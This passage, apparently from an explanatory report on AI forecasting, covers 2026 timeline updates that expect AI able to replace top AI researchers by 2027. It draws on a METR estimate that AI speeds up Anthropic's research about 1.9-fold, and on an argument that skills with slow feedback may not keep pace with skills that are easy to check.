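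In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and programmers' speed-up from AI as ways to set the date. The forecast changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

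Their main new evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025. METR estimates the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. On that guess, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4% for November.

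This is strong evidence about skills like lock-breaking, because most of the tests in METR's combined score have clear goals and answers that a marker can check, and programming and AI research also give fairly quick feedback. It is much weaker evidence about recruiting informants. AI could go from automating research to beating experts at nearly everything, perhaps within a year, only if the slow skills closely followed the fast ones, either because general ability carries over or because the automated researchers find a way to learn from very little. Reed argues that the slow skills won't follow closely, and a score based mostly on checkable tests can't settle the question.
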